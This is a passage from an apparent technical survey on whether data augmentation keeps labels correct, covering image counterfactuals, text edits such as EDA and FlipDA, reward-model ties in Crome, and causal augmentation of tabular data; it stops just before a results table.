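Standard augmentation consisted of cropping, rotation, colour changes and erasing, none of which separates view from disease. It did no better than no augmentation, as the analysis by Reddy and colleagues would predict. View-flipped copies greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on view, and the AUC of 0.68 shows that it didn't achieve this by giving every image the same answer. When the data had no added bias, the copies made no clear difference to the change rate (0.085 against 0.070).

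However, the evidence comes mainly from generated images. Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator to make the training copies and another to test the classifiers, so that a classifier couldn't do well just by learning one generator's artifacts. But both versions adapt a pretrained generator to the same X-rays and rely on the same graph, so they may share errors. On real X-rays, all four classifiers had about the same AUC. The gap in AUC between the two views was smallest with duplicated rare combinations (0.03); with flipped copies it was 0.07. X-rays of the same patients in both positions would be a better test.

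As with the retinal photographs, the correct edit depends on the causal graph. In a separate experiment, Xing and colleagues assumed that effusion affects the view, because sicker patients are more likely to lie down. Under that assumption, adding or removing effusion should sometimes change the view too, and it did in 307 of 1,500 pictures.

### One change at a time

Many generators change several things at once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier for blond hair, trained on photographs of celebrities. An edit meant to change hair colour may also change the person's apparent gender, because the two are correlated in the data. The edited picture may then have the correct hair-colour label but still teach the classifier the false association between hair colour and gender. If the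 label is "female" instead, the unintended change of gender makes it wrong.

Their method represents an image as a sum of many separate components, changes one of them, and generates the new picture. It looks for changes that flip a classifier's answer. A person then compares the pictures from before and after the change and decides whether the component is real evidence for the class or a spurious feature. The researchers use edits along the spurious components to retrain the classifier.

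They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. The classifier relied partly on a view down a receding track. Correcting for that component once raised accuracy, averaged over groups defined by car type and the presence of tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%, which cut the average error by about a fifth.

The human check mattered because the components' automatically assigned names were misleading. Components named "bin" and "travelling" sound irrelevant to the type of railway car, but changing them altered the car's body. Anyone who had trusted the names and kept the old labels would have added mislabeled examples to the training data.

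A person makes one decision per component instead of one per picture, which saves a lot of work. But a component that is irrelevant to the label in most pictures can still change it in a few, just as a half-turn leaves an 8 as an 8 but turns a 6 into a 9.

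## Text rewriting, paraphrase and counterfactual edits

A program can make a photograph 1% darker, but the smallest edit to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a character or a word, and that can be enough to reverse the label. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) gives the example of a randomly added "not", which may turn praise into a complaint.

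A few edits are nearly safe. Occasional typos, such as "wahle" for "whale", mostly preserve the label according to Pluščec and Šnajder, and extra punctuation leaves every word in place. The safety of other edits depends on the task. Replacing one name with another rarely changes how positive a review is, but it can change whether a news report supports a statement. *FlipDA* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a program changed "Lake Titicaca" to "Lake Havasu" in the statement but not in the report, so the report no longer supported the statement.

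### One sentence, seven edits

Take the sentence "From the first scene on, the plot is never dull", from a film review with the label "positive". The table gives invented but typical results of seven operations:

| Operation | A harmless result | A result that can break the label |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | …the plot is never boring | …the plot is never blunt |
| Embedding replacement | …the story is never dull | …the plot is always dull |
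| Random insertion | …the story plot is never dull | …the boring plot is never dull |
| Random swap | …the plot never is dull | From the dull scene on, the plot is never first |
| Random deletion | From the first scene, the plot is never dull | From the first scene on, the plot is dull |
| Back-translation | The plot is never boring from the first scene | The plot is not always boring from the first scene |
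| Language-model paraphrase | The story holds your attention from the opening scene | The story is watchable from the opening scene |

Synonym replacement usually relies on a dictionary such as WordNet, which groups words by meaning. The program doesn't identify which meaning a word has in the sentence, so it may treat "dull" as the opposite of "sharp".

Embedding replacement replaces a word with one that has a similar vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear nearby. Opposites often have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts. For example, both "good" and "bad" can complete "the food was ___", and both "never" and "always" can come before "dull".

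*EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) combines synonym replacement with random insertion, swapping and deletion. The parameter α controls the strength of the edits. With α = 0.1 and a 10-word sentence, the program replaces one word, inserts one synonym, makes one swap, or deletes each word with 10% probability. Replacement and insertion skip very common words such as "the", but deletion can remove any word, including "not".

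Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back. Like a paraphrase by a language model, it usually produces fluent text, so mistakes are harder to notice. Replacing "never dull" with "watchable", for example, may not change the label if the only options are positive and negative, but it probably does if the label is a rating out of five stars.

### How often people keep the label

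The best way to measure label preservation in text is to have people relabel it. Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can vectors read minds better than experts?* for a test of children's mindreading, their ability to work out what other people think, feel or want. The children answered questions about short stories and a silent film, and researchers scored each answer 0, 1 or 2.

The researchers applied seven strategies to these answers. Two trained annotators then independently scored 1,155 question-answer pairs, 165 for each strategy, in random order:

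| Strategy | Original score still correct | Too incoherent to score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an opening phrase, such as "I think that" | 96% | 1% |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 94.5% | 3.5% |
| Synonyms that experts chose for each question | 94% | 2% |
| Synonyms from WordNet | 83% | 10% |
| Similar words by FastText vectors | 77% | 10% |
| Substitutes from PPDB, a paraphrase database | 73% | 12% |
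| Similar words by GloVe vectors | 68% | 17% |

The experts' synonyms depended on the question, so "men" could become "burglars" in answers to one question about the film. WordNet's synonyms did not depend on the question and preserved the score less often. The two sets of word vectors did worse still, and with each, more than a tenth of the altered answers made sense but seemed to deserve a different score.

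Some of the apparent changes may be disagreements about scoring. When annotators scored unedited answers from another group of children, they agreed with each other 94% of the time. Re-scoring unedited answers might therefore have given rates similar to those of the top three strategies, which may have changed almost no scores. With only 165 pairs per strategy, the differences between the three are also too small to rank them.

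All seven strategies improved the classifiers. Kovatchev and colleagues added 4,125 altered answers to the 11,311 originals, and the F1 score on held-out answers rose from 0.925 to between 0.942 and 0.947. The answers altered with GloVe raised it to 0.942, even though nearly a third of their labels were wrong or meaningless. On answers from new children, the score rose much less, from 0.889 to between 0.890 and 0.894.

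The more faithful strategies had an advantage, but adding more examples helped more than choosing more faithful ones. Training on all combinations of the three best strategies gave an F1 of 0.985 on held-out answers and 0.898 on new children, compared with 0.978 and 0.895 for the combined set from the other four.

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) wanted to check whether chatbots answer differently when someone rewords a question, so they needed paraphrases that sounded like real users. In *Say It Another Way*, they had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 (both since superseded), rewrite short descriptions of people in everyday situations. Annotators judged 4,452 paraphrases and accepted one as valid only if it followed the instructions, sounded natural and kept the meaning.

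The validity rate therefore understates how often the meaning survived. The annotators also recorded what was wrong with the invalid paraphrases, which makes it possible to estimate the share that changed the meaning:

| Requested change | Valid (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) | Changed meaning (GPT-4o, DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| More formal style | 92%, 89% | 2%, 4% |
| Different prepositions | 82%, 65% | 2%, 2% |
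| Synonyms | 77%, 62% | 9%, 20% |
| African American English | 72%, 76% | 0%, 1% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33%, 39% | 21%, 11% |

These estimates may be too low, because the published figures assign each invalid paraphrase to only one kind of error, and a paraphrase that ignored the instructions may also have changed the meaning. In most failures with the passive, the models ignored the instructions by adding synonyms or leaving things out.

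Even changing a preposition can alter the meaning. "Interviewing an engineering candidate for a software company" became "from a software company", which changes the candidate's employer. Synonyms were the hardest to judge. One annotator accepted "avoided a lot of work" as a paraphrase of "missed a lot of work", and another rejected it. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.23 for GPT-4o's synonyms and 0.16 for DeepSeek's, so the rates for synonyms are much less certain than those for formal style, where kappa was above 0.75.

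A change in meaning doesn't always change the label, either. If the label were the description's topic, both versions of the job interview would have the same label.

### Similar vectors, different labels

To test whether EDA preserves labels, Wei and Zou trained a network to classify statements as pros or cons of a product. They made nine altered copies of each test sentence, ran the originals and copies through the network, and plotted the vectors from its last internal layer in two dimensions. Because the copies lay close to their originals, Wei and Zou concluded that EDA mostly preserves labels, without asking people to check them.

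This is weak evidence because the last layer contains mainly what the network uses to choose between the two classes. A network that has learned to ignore "never" will give nearly the same vector to "the plot is never dull" and "the plot is dull", so a plot of the vectors would suggest that the edit had preserved the label when it had changed it. A plot of many points can also look tidy when 5% or 10% of the labels are wrong. Kovatchev and colleagues also object that, in language, a small difference between vectors can correspond to a large difference in meaning.

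Word overlap can be a misleading guide to whether a rewrite keeps the original label. One measure of overlap is the cosine similarity between two sentences' word counts, which is 1 for identical counts and 0 for sentences with no words in common. Deleting "never" from the film sentence reverses its label, yet the result has a similarity of 0.96 to the original. The rewrite "The story holds your attention from the opening scene" scores only 0.52, although it keeps the label.

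Modern sentence vectors are much better than word counts at recognising paraphrases, but the similarity between two vectors still doesn't measure whether a rewrite preserves the label. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, used such vectors to compare methods on online comments expressing rare emotions. The average similarity to the original was 0.87 for back-translation with DeepL, a translation service, 0.85 for back-translation with GPT-4, and about 0.7 for GPT-4's paraphrases, which changed more of the words.

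Back-translation with GPT-4-turbo scored 0.15, and its output averaged more than twice the original length. A score that low suggests something went wrong. The difference between 0.87 and 0.7 is harder to interpret, because a comment can keep its emotion while losing other details, or lose its emotion when a single word changes.

### When deleting words helps more

EDA helped most when there was little data. Across five classification tasks and two kinds of network, it raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training sentences, and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets.

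Wei and Zou also tested each operation separately. Random deletion gave the largest gains at low strength, even though it can remove the one word that determines the label. At high strength it hurt performance severely, probably because sentences missing up to half their words are often unintelligible. Synonym replacement also helped at low strength and hurt at high strength, while insertion was more stable. Pluščec and Šnajder claim more broadly that random swaps and deletions help more than replacement and insertion but are less safe.

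Replacing words with synonyms isn't always safer than swapping them. In the mindreading answers, swapping words preserved the score more often than replacing them with WordNet synonyms. Those swaps involved only neighbouring words, whereas EDA can swap words from opposite ends of a sentence.

The example of the dull plot suggests why deletion can help despite the wrong labels. Suppose that "the plot is dull" and "the plot is never dull" are equally common in the reviews. If the program deletes "never" with probability p, the share of copies reading "the plot is dull" that have the wrong label is

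p / (1 + p)

This is 9% at p = 0.1 and 33% at p = 0.5, so the correct label remains the most common. Deletion may also encourage the classifier to use several clues in a review instead of depending on one word.

The result changes if the negated phrase is much more common. With 20 reviews containing "never dull" for every one containing "dull", deletion at p = 0.1 produces two copies of "the plot is dull" labelled positive for every one labelled negative. The classifier would then learn to label that sentence positive. As with the sixes and nines, the damage depends on which inputs get the wrong labels.

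These gains came from networks trained for each task, not from pretrained language models. Wei and Zou expected EDA to add little to models such as BERT, which have already trained on large amounts of text, and later work largely agrees. Pluščec and Šnajder cite evidence that such models already respond in nearly the same way to a sentence and a copy with words replaced by synonyms, so they have less to learn from augmentation.

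### Reusing real examples

If wrong labels are the main problem with altered text, one remedy is to reuse real examples unchanged. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared 11 augmentation methods on seven datasets and found that this approach was hard to outperform.

The reuse method, EmbSMOTE, picks a point between the vectors of two training examples from the same class. It then finds the real example from that class whose vector is nearest to that point and adds another copy of it to the training data. The method creates no new text, so the labels are as reliable as they were before.

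Seven of the other methods used language models to write new examples. Each method doubled a training set of 5,000 examples. The table shows F1 averaged over classes for five of the datasets, in order of how unequal the class sizes were:

| Dataset | Largest class ÷ smallest | No augmentation | Reused examples | Best model-written method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.3 | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.879 |
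| Six emotions | 9.5 | 0.801 | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| 13 emotions | 15.6 | 0.460 | 0.597 | 0.560 |
| Types of question | 15.9 | 0.903 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| 28 emotions | 528 | 0.182 | 0.292 | 0.257 |

Over all seven datasets, the methods that use model-written text were significantly worse than EmbSMOTE in 26 comparisons, statistically tied in 20 and significantly better in two. Both improvements were smaller than 0.01 and occurred on datasets with classes of nearly equal size. One further comparison was impossible because four of five runs crashed. The gap was negligible on the balanced datasets and large on the emotion datasets, but it didn't grow steadily with imbalance, contrary to Inoshita's conclusion. CIEGAD, the most elaborate of these methods, trailed EmbSMOTE by 0.076 on the dataset with 13 emotions and by 0.063 on the one with 28.

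Inoshita attributes these losses to generated text that didn't belong to its intended class. This is plausible, but Inoshita inferred it from vectors and scores instead of having people label the text. The generated examples also differed from real ones in other ways, including length. When a model received only the class name, its examples were two to four times as long as the real ones. The benchmark therefore supports using correctly labelled copies in this setting, but doesn't establish that label errors caused the gap.

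Some of the improvement over no augmentation may come from extra training steps rather than the added text. Every model went through its training set three times, so doubling the data also doubled the number of steps. Inserting punctuation alone raised F1 on 13 emotions from 0.460 to 0.596, almost as much as EmbSMOTE did.

Repeating examples can also help with rare classes. Radliński and colleagues repeated the examples of five rare emotions three times, which raised F1 on those emotions from 0.21 to 0.33 with one model and from 0.17 to 0.23 with another. But repetition can't add information missing from the data. In Inoshita's dataset of 28 emotions, some classes had as few as three examples. On the six hardest classes, EmbSMOTE scored zero, while two of the methods that use model-written examples occasionally scored above zero.

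The text generators had only 8 billion parameters. Replacing Llama 3.1 with the newer Qwen3 in CIEGAD raised its score on 28 emotions from 0.229 to 0.281, no longer significantly below EmbSMOTE's 0.292. On 13 emotions, CIEGAD was still clearly behind, at 0.545 against 0.597. Changing the model closed most of the gap on the 28-emotion dataset, the most imbalanced one, which is evidence against Inoshita's view that the bottleneck is the basic approach rather than the model's quality. The best models today are far more capable than either of these, and Inoshita acknowledges that larger models might change the conclusions.

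The amount of training data may matter too. CIEGAD scored slightly higher than EmbSMOTE with 500 examples of the 13 emotions (0.079 against 0.074) and with 1,000 (0.200 against 0.184). These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they are only weak evidence that generated text is better when real text is scarce.

### Changing the label on purpose

A text edit can also change the label on purpose, like the half-turned 6 relabelled "9". Zhou and colleagues compared such edits with label-preserving ones, writing both by hand. They used only 32 training examples per task and wrote two altered versions of each example. One version replaced words with similar ones and kept the label, while the other made the smallest change that would reverse it. The table gives the accuracy of a large pretrained language model:

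| Task | No augmentation | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a text supports a statement (RTE) | 68.1% | 67.6% | 76.1% |
| A similar task with three answers (CB) | 81.6% | 82.1% | 91.1% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 79.5% | 78.5% | 85.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 78.2% | 78.6% | 77.7% |
| Choosing a likely cause or effect | 90.3% | 91.3% | 90.3% |

A small edit that reverses the label shows which words are responsible for the change. "The plot is never dull" and "the plot is dull" differ only in "never", so a classifier must use that word to label both correctly. A pair with the same label carries less information, because a classifier that ignores "never" can still label both sentences the same way.

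Zhou and colleagues also tested how much EDA's wrong labels matter. In a separate experiment on RTE, DeBERTa, a language model with over a billion parameters, was 82.0% accurate without augmentation and 77.4% accurate with EDA. One altered text had lost the word "rabies", and so no longer supported the statement that there had been a case of rabies. Replacing the wrongly labelled copies with the originals raised accuracy to 80.8%. Correcting the copies' labels instead raised it to 83.4%, which was better than no augmentation.

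With ALBERT, a smaller model, accuracy was 61.4% without augmentation, 58.3% with EDA and 61.1% with corrected labels. Wrong labels therefore caused much of the drop in accuracy in both models. Zhou and colleagues caution that their judgement of the labels was partly subjective.

Their automatic method, FlipDA, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original examples.
2. Blank out some of the words in each example, and have the language model T5 fill the gaps to suit either the old label or a different one.
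3. For each label, keep the version to which the classifier gives that label with the highest probability.
4. Retrain the classifier on the originals and the selected versions.

Across eight tasks, the method raised DeBERTa's average score from 77.4 to 80.2. On six of the tasks, the average was 74.7 without augmentation, 74.3 with only label-preserving versions, 76.7 with only label-changing ones and 78.6 with both. Label-preserving versions therefore helped only when combined with label-changing ones. A weakness is that the method uses the classifier to select examples whose new labels seem correct, so it may select ones that repeat the classifier's mistakes.

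### What the editors leave alone

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had already collected label-changing edits on a larger scale by paying crowd workers to revise film reviews and pairs of sentences. The workers had to make the text fit a different label, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. Classifiers trained only on the originals did poorly on the revisions, and vice versa, but classifiers trained on both did well on both.

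These edits were meant to stop a classifier from relying on spurious features. If horror films get worse reviews in the data, a classifier may learn to treat the word "horror" as evidence of a negative review. Changing a negative horror review into a positive one leaves "horror" in place, so the word appears in both the negative original and the positive edit.

The results on data from other sources were mixed, and *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) explains why. The workers who edit the texts change only some of the features that determine the label. Other useful features stay the same while the label changes, so the classifier learns to ignore them along with the irrelevant ones.

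Suppose that "half the audience left early" appears in 300 of 1,000 negative reviews and 10 of 1,000 positive ones, so 97% of the reviews with this phrase are negative. Workers then write an opposite version of every review by changing adjectives such as "awful", but leave the phrase alone. In the combined data, the phrase appears in 310 negative and 310 positive reviews, so it no longer helps a classifier predict the label. The edits have removed a useful clue in the same way that they remove a spurious one such as the word "horror".

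Joshi and He also show that such edits can strengthen a false association. If workers often reverse a statement by inserting "not", a classifier may learn to treat "not" by itself as a sign of contradiction. Their experiments on two collections of human edits suggest that the edits were too similar. More varied edits would change more of the useful features, so the classifier would discard fewer of them.

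This is consistent with the gains in FlipDA. Zhou and colleagues used test sets from the same source as the training data, whereas Joshi and He were interested in new sources. With only 32 examples, learning one useful clue may also outweigh the loss of others.

### Using a causal graph to choose the edit

One way to avoid removing useful clues is to edit only a known nuisance factor and keep the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal graph to choose that factor. Its main application is predicting diagnoses from clinical notes. What a note contains depends on both the patient's condition and the person who wrote it. Who writes the note may also be correlated with the diagnosis, for example because a specialist sees the sickest patients. A classifier can then learn to recognise the specialist's style instead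 of the disease.

The counterfactual is the note that another caregiver would have written about the same patient. Feder and colleagues approximate this note with a language model, and use additional records to match notes and estimate how writing differs between caregivers. Like the room light in the retinal photographs, the caregiver writing the note doesn't cause the diagnosis, so the label stays the same.

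A simpler remedy is to give more weight to rare combinations of writer and diagnosis. But if only five of a caregiver's 1,000 notes concern a certain disease, weighting makes the classifier depend heavily on those five. Rewriting can produce a version of every relevant note in that caregiver's style. Feder and colleagues show that rewriting can require less data than weighting. In their experiments on clinical notes and partly synthetic text, classifiers trained with rewritten text were also more accurate under changed conditions than those trained with other methods for learning invariant predictors.

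To use the method, researchers must know that the caregiver is a nuisance factor and have a record of who wrote each note. The rewriting must also change only the style. If one caregiver always mentions a patient's breathing and another rarely does, a realistic rewrite may remove evidence of disease, as darkening did in the retinal photographs.

### Reward models and tied answers

Reward models raise a similar problem. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot or choose among its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the better answers are usually longer, the model may learn to give longer answers higher scores.

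Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine edits to qualities that should matter with pairs of answers that should tie. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

1. Ask a language model to list the qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. Have it rewrite an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and mark the better version as preferred.
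3. Attach pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question, and mark each pair as a tie.
4. Keep mainly the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. Train the final reward model on the original pairs and the selected new ones.

The ties are there because rewriting rarely changes just one thing. Suppose that making an explanation of rainbows more accurate also makes it longer. If the reward model's score is a × accuracy + b × length, and both accuracy and length rise by 1, then the preferred version scores a + b higher. A large b could produce this gap even if a were zero. But as answers to "How do I boil an egg?", both explanations are equally useless, so accuracy about rainbows no longer counts. Their scores now differ only by b, and training the model to score them equally pushes b towards zero.

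In general, if Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],  where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Nobody has to list the spurious features, because the tie penalises any feature that makes the scores differ.

On RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better answer, a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM, an earlier augmentation method, and 87.8% with Crome. Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome scored 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points higher than RRM. The gains were largest on safety questions, at 6.5 to 12.4 points. On ordinary chat, Crome did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six comparisons.

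Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording and irrelevant additions. In another test, each reward model chose the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 rated Crome's choice better 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, with the rest ties. Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench fell to 2.6 points when Srivastava and colleagues generated the edits with the smaller Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

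Srivastava and colleagues also tried marking an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, which is the usual label-preserving approach. All the versions with ties beat edits alone, but attaching an unrelated question to the answers worked best on RewardBench. They point out that a paraphrase may accidentally change an answer's quality. Attaching a different question avoids this because it leaves the answers unedited.

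Labeling the two answers a tie still assumes that they are equally good. Two explanations of rainbows are equally useless as answers to a question about boiling an egg, but instructions for making a weapon and a polite refusal are not equally acceptable, whatever the question. Crome also assumes that the language model can identify the qualities that matter and edit one without changing the others.

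The theoretical argument for Crome relies on even stronger assumptions: that every quality is either present or absent, that edits are perfect, and that the true score has a simple mathematical form. Under these conditions, the error bound grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, so a model could cope with very many of them. But the theorem also assumes that changing a relevant quality never changes a spurious feature. The rainbow example violates this assumption, because making the answer more accurate also made it longer. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the unrelated questions partly to deal with such cases. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the full method than the theorem is.

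## Tabular data, where symmetries are rarely known

For images and text, people can usually name changes that should preserve the label, such as flipping a photograph of a dog or adding "I think that" to an answer. Such changes are much harder to name for a table row that lists a patient's age as 54, drug dose as 20 mg and blood pressure as 135. Each column has its own unit and meaning, so no single operation suits them all. Reordering the columns or converting milligrams to grams preserves every label, but the result is only the same patient's data in a different format.

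Flipping a photo of a dog is safe because people know before training that the mirrored photo still shows a dog. To safely add 5 mg to the dose in a patient's row, they would need to know that the extra 5 mg makes no difference to the patient's outcome, which is often what the model is supposed to find out. Subject knowledge occasionally supplies a symmetry, as economics did for cigarette sales, but there is no such rule for age, dose and blood pressure.

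The columns also depend on one another. If someone changes only the age of an 80 kg patient from 54 to 4, the record becomes absurd. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting*, warn that even minor changes can make a row invalid or introduce false relationships. Such damage is harder to notice in a row of numbers than in a photograph.

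### What the usual operations assume

Adding noise to a row assumes that small changes don't affect its label, which is false near a threshold. Suppose a hospital labels patients "hypertensive" when their blood pressure is 140 or more, and a program adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the readings. A reading of 120 almost never crosses the threshold, but a reading of 138 crosses it about a third of the time and keeps the label "not hypertensive". If equally many patients lie just above and just below 140, the errors balance and the best boundary stays at 140. If more lie below, which is likely, the boundary moves up.

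Swapping cells between rows with the same label assumes that, within a class, the swapped column is independent of the others. This assumption can fail when the label depends on an interaction between columns. Suppose a drug is safe up to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. An 80 kg adult on 600 mg and a 15 kg child on 100 mg are both labelled "safe". Swapping their doses puts the child on 40 mg per kilogram, which is above the limit, but the child's row keeps the label "safe".

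Masking a cell is justified only if the remaining columns are enough to determine the label. If the program leaves the child's dose blank, the label is still true of the child, but the row no longer contains the evidence for it, as with the blacked-out retinal photograph. Filling in the average dose of 350 mg is worse, because the row then describes a child on a dangerous dose.

SMOTE, a method from 2002 for enlarging rare classes, interpolates instead. It takes a row x from the rare class, picks one of its nearest neighbours x′ in the same class, and creates a row at a random point on the line between them:

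x_new = x + u(x′ − x),  with u drawn between 0 and 1

The text version in Inoshita's benchmark used such points only to find real examples to repeat. SMOTE assumes that any point between two neighbouring rows of the same class also belongs to that class. A single threshold can't violate this assumption, since both rows are on the same side of it. The dosing rule can't violate it either. Halfway between the adult and the child is a 47.5 kg patient on 350 mg, which is about 7 mg per kilogram and safe.

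Interpolating between two members of a class can produce a wrong label when the class has two separate parts. Blood potassium is dangerous when it is too low or too high, so the midpoint between two "abnormal" patients at 2.9 and 5.9 is a normal 4.4. Choosing near neighbours usually prevents this when there are many rows, but when the class has only a handful, the nearest neighbour may be on the other side of the normal range.

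A generative model learns how all the columns, including the label, vary together, and produces new rows. These rows have no original label to keep, so augmentation relies on the model having learned how the label depends on the other columns. If patients count as hypertensive from a blood pressure of 140 and the data has few rows near that threshold, the model may learn it imprecisely and produce patients at 143 labelled "not hypertensive".

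Interactions can be even harder for a generator to reproduce. Suppose drug A works only for carriers of a gene and drug B only for non-carriers, half the patients are carriers, and doctors choose the drug by tossing a coin. Half the patients on each drug recover, as do half the carriers and half the non-carriers, so neither the drug nor the gene is correlated with recovery. A simple generator that reproduces only the correlations between pairs of columns, such as a Gaussian copula, would give half its rows the wrong outcome.

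### Keeping the mechanisms instead of the label

Causal augmentation assumes that the mechanisms that produce the columns stay the same, but it allows the label to change. If a drug lowers blood pressure, a patient on a higher dose should have a lower reading, so copying the old reading into the new row would be a mistake. The method assumes that the drug works the same way however the dose is chosen, as it would if a hospital changed its prescribing rules, so a program can choose another dose and calculate a new reading.

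The simplest version uses only knowledge of which columns are independent. *Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) illustrates a 2021 method by Teshima and Sugiyama with two rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the two columns are independent, any value of one can occur with any value of the other, so the method adds (0, 1) and (1, 0). The columns are perfectly correlated in the original rows but uncorrelated in the enlarged set.

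If the second column is the label, each added row repeats an original row's input with a different label, so both additions violate label invariance. They are still reasonable if the columns are independent, but wrong if the first column causes the second.

Most useful columns aren't independent, but two columns may be independent given a third. Suppose age influences the dose, and the dose influences blood pressure, but age has no other effect on blood pressure. Among patients on the same dose, age and blood pressure are then independent, so the method can exchange ages between these patients. If age also raises blood pressure directly, the exchange creates rows that misrepresent the relationship between age and blood pressure.

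Two patients rarely have exactly the same values, so the method also uses near matches and gives closer ones more weight. It considers every way of assembling a row from observed cells, which gives ten billion combinations for 100 rows and 5 columns. The program discards combinations whose weight falls below a threshold.

In *A Guide for Practical Use of ADMG Causal Data Augmentation*, Poinsot and Leite (2023) tested causal data augmentation on simulated data, giving the method the correct graph. It improved the predictions of boosted decision trees with at least 300 rows but not with 100, so the minimum could lie anywhere in between. Small samples are difficult because the method needs several observed rows with similar causes before it can recombine them. The method also spread outliers into the new rows, and only a narrow range of thresholds improved the predictions.

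The method did better with more columns, because a larger graph with the same small number of arrows per column implies more independences. Poinsot and Leite recommend using it to refine an estimate of the data's distribution, not to compensate for a lack of data. They didn't test the method with a wrong graph.

### Regenerating a value

A causal graph contains more information than the independences it implies. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independences, although the causes run in opposite directions. Gajewski and colleagues also use the directions in their Causal-Residual Bootstrapping (CRB), which assumes that each column equals some function of its direct causes plus independent noise.

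Suppose that B = 2A + noise, and that the data contain three rows:

| A | B | 2A | Residual (B − 2A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6 | 0.2 |

The residuals estimate the noise, which is independent of A, so the residual from the first row could equally have occurred when A was 2. CRB can therefore generate a row with A = 2 and B = 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. If B is the label, CRB has computed a new label from the mechanism instead of copying the 3.8 observed with A = 2. Combining three values of A with three residuals gives nine rows, six of them new.

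In practice the rule B = 2A is unknown, so CRB estimates it by regression. Fitting a straight line to these three rows gives B = 0.47 + 1.85A, which changes the first row's residual from 0.5 to 0.18 and makes the generated value 4.35. Errors in the estimated mechanism, which are likely with so few rows, carry over into every generated row.

For larger graphs, the method works from causes to effects:

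1. For each column with direct causes in the graph, fit a model that predicts it from them, and save the residuals.
2. To start a new row, draw a value for each column without causes from the values in the data.
3. Fill in each remaining column by predicting it from the new row's values and adding a randomly chosen residual.

With only A and B, a linear regression would gain nothing from this method, because the nine rows scatter evenly around the line that produced them. Gajewski and colleagues say the method needs a chain of at least three columns before it can help. If A causes B and B causes C, the graph specifies that A affects C only through B. A model predicting B from A and C would otherwise have to learn this from the data.

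For linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise and a correct graph, this kind of knowledge provably reduces the expected prediction error by C/N, where N is the number of rows and C depends on the graph and the data. Doubling the number of rows therefore halves the reduction.

CRB also assumes independent noise. If blood pressure varies much more among old patients than among young ones, CRB may give a 20-year-old a deviation that only occurs at 80. Adding a residual makes no sense for a yes-or-no label, which needs a different model of the mechanism.

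### A device with a known graph

It is hard to test such methods on real data, because the true graph is rarely known. Gajewski and colleagues used measurements from the Causal Chamber, a physical device with light sources, polarisers and sensors. Its construction determines which variables affect which. They trained boosted trees to predict each of 20 variables from the others, using 100 real rows plus generated ones. The table shows where each method lowered the squared error most, compared with no augmentation, and where it raised it most:

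| Method | Source of the new rows | Best variable | Worst variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRB | Known graph and residuals | Green light: −0.227 | Infrared sensor 3: +0.006 |
| Teshima and Sugiyama | Known graph and recombined cells | Polariser angle 1: 0.000 | LED setting l_21: +0.169 |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion model | Red light: −0.016 | LED setting l_11: +0.244 |
| TVAE | Autoencoder | Current: +0.024 | Green light: +0.221 |
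| CTGAN | Two competing networks | LED setting l_12: −0.001 | Green light: +0.451 |
| ARF | Random forests | LED setting l_12: −0.118 | Polariser angle 1: +0.889 |

CRB lowered the average error from 0.422 to 0.383, and every other method in the table raised it. Teshima and Sugiyama's method used the same correct graph as CRB but did not beat ordinary training at any sample size, so a correct graph is not enough by itself. CRB's advantage shrank as the number of rows grew, as the theory predicts.

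Almost half of CRB's average gain comes from six LED settings whose errors stayed above 1. If the variables were scaled to a variance of 1, as seems likely from the figures, always guessing the average would do about as well, so on these six settings CRB mainly stopped the model from fitting noise. CRB also roughly halved the errors for the red, green and blue lights (from 0.410 to 0.184 for green), which is stronger evidence that it helps.

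### When the graph is a guess

People usually have to estimate the graph as well. In another experiment, Gajewski and colleagues learned a graph from 100 rows and trained the predictor on generated rows alone. The comparison was a predictor trained on the 100 original rows. These are the average squared errors:

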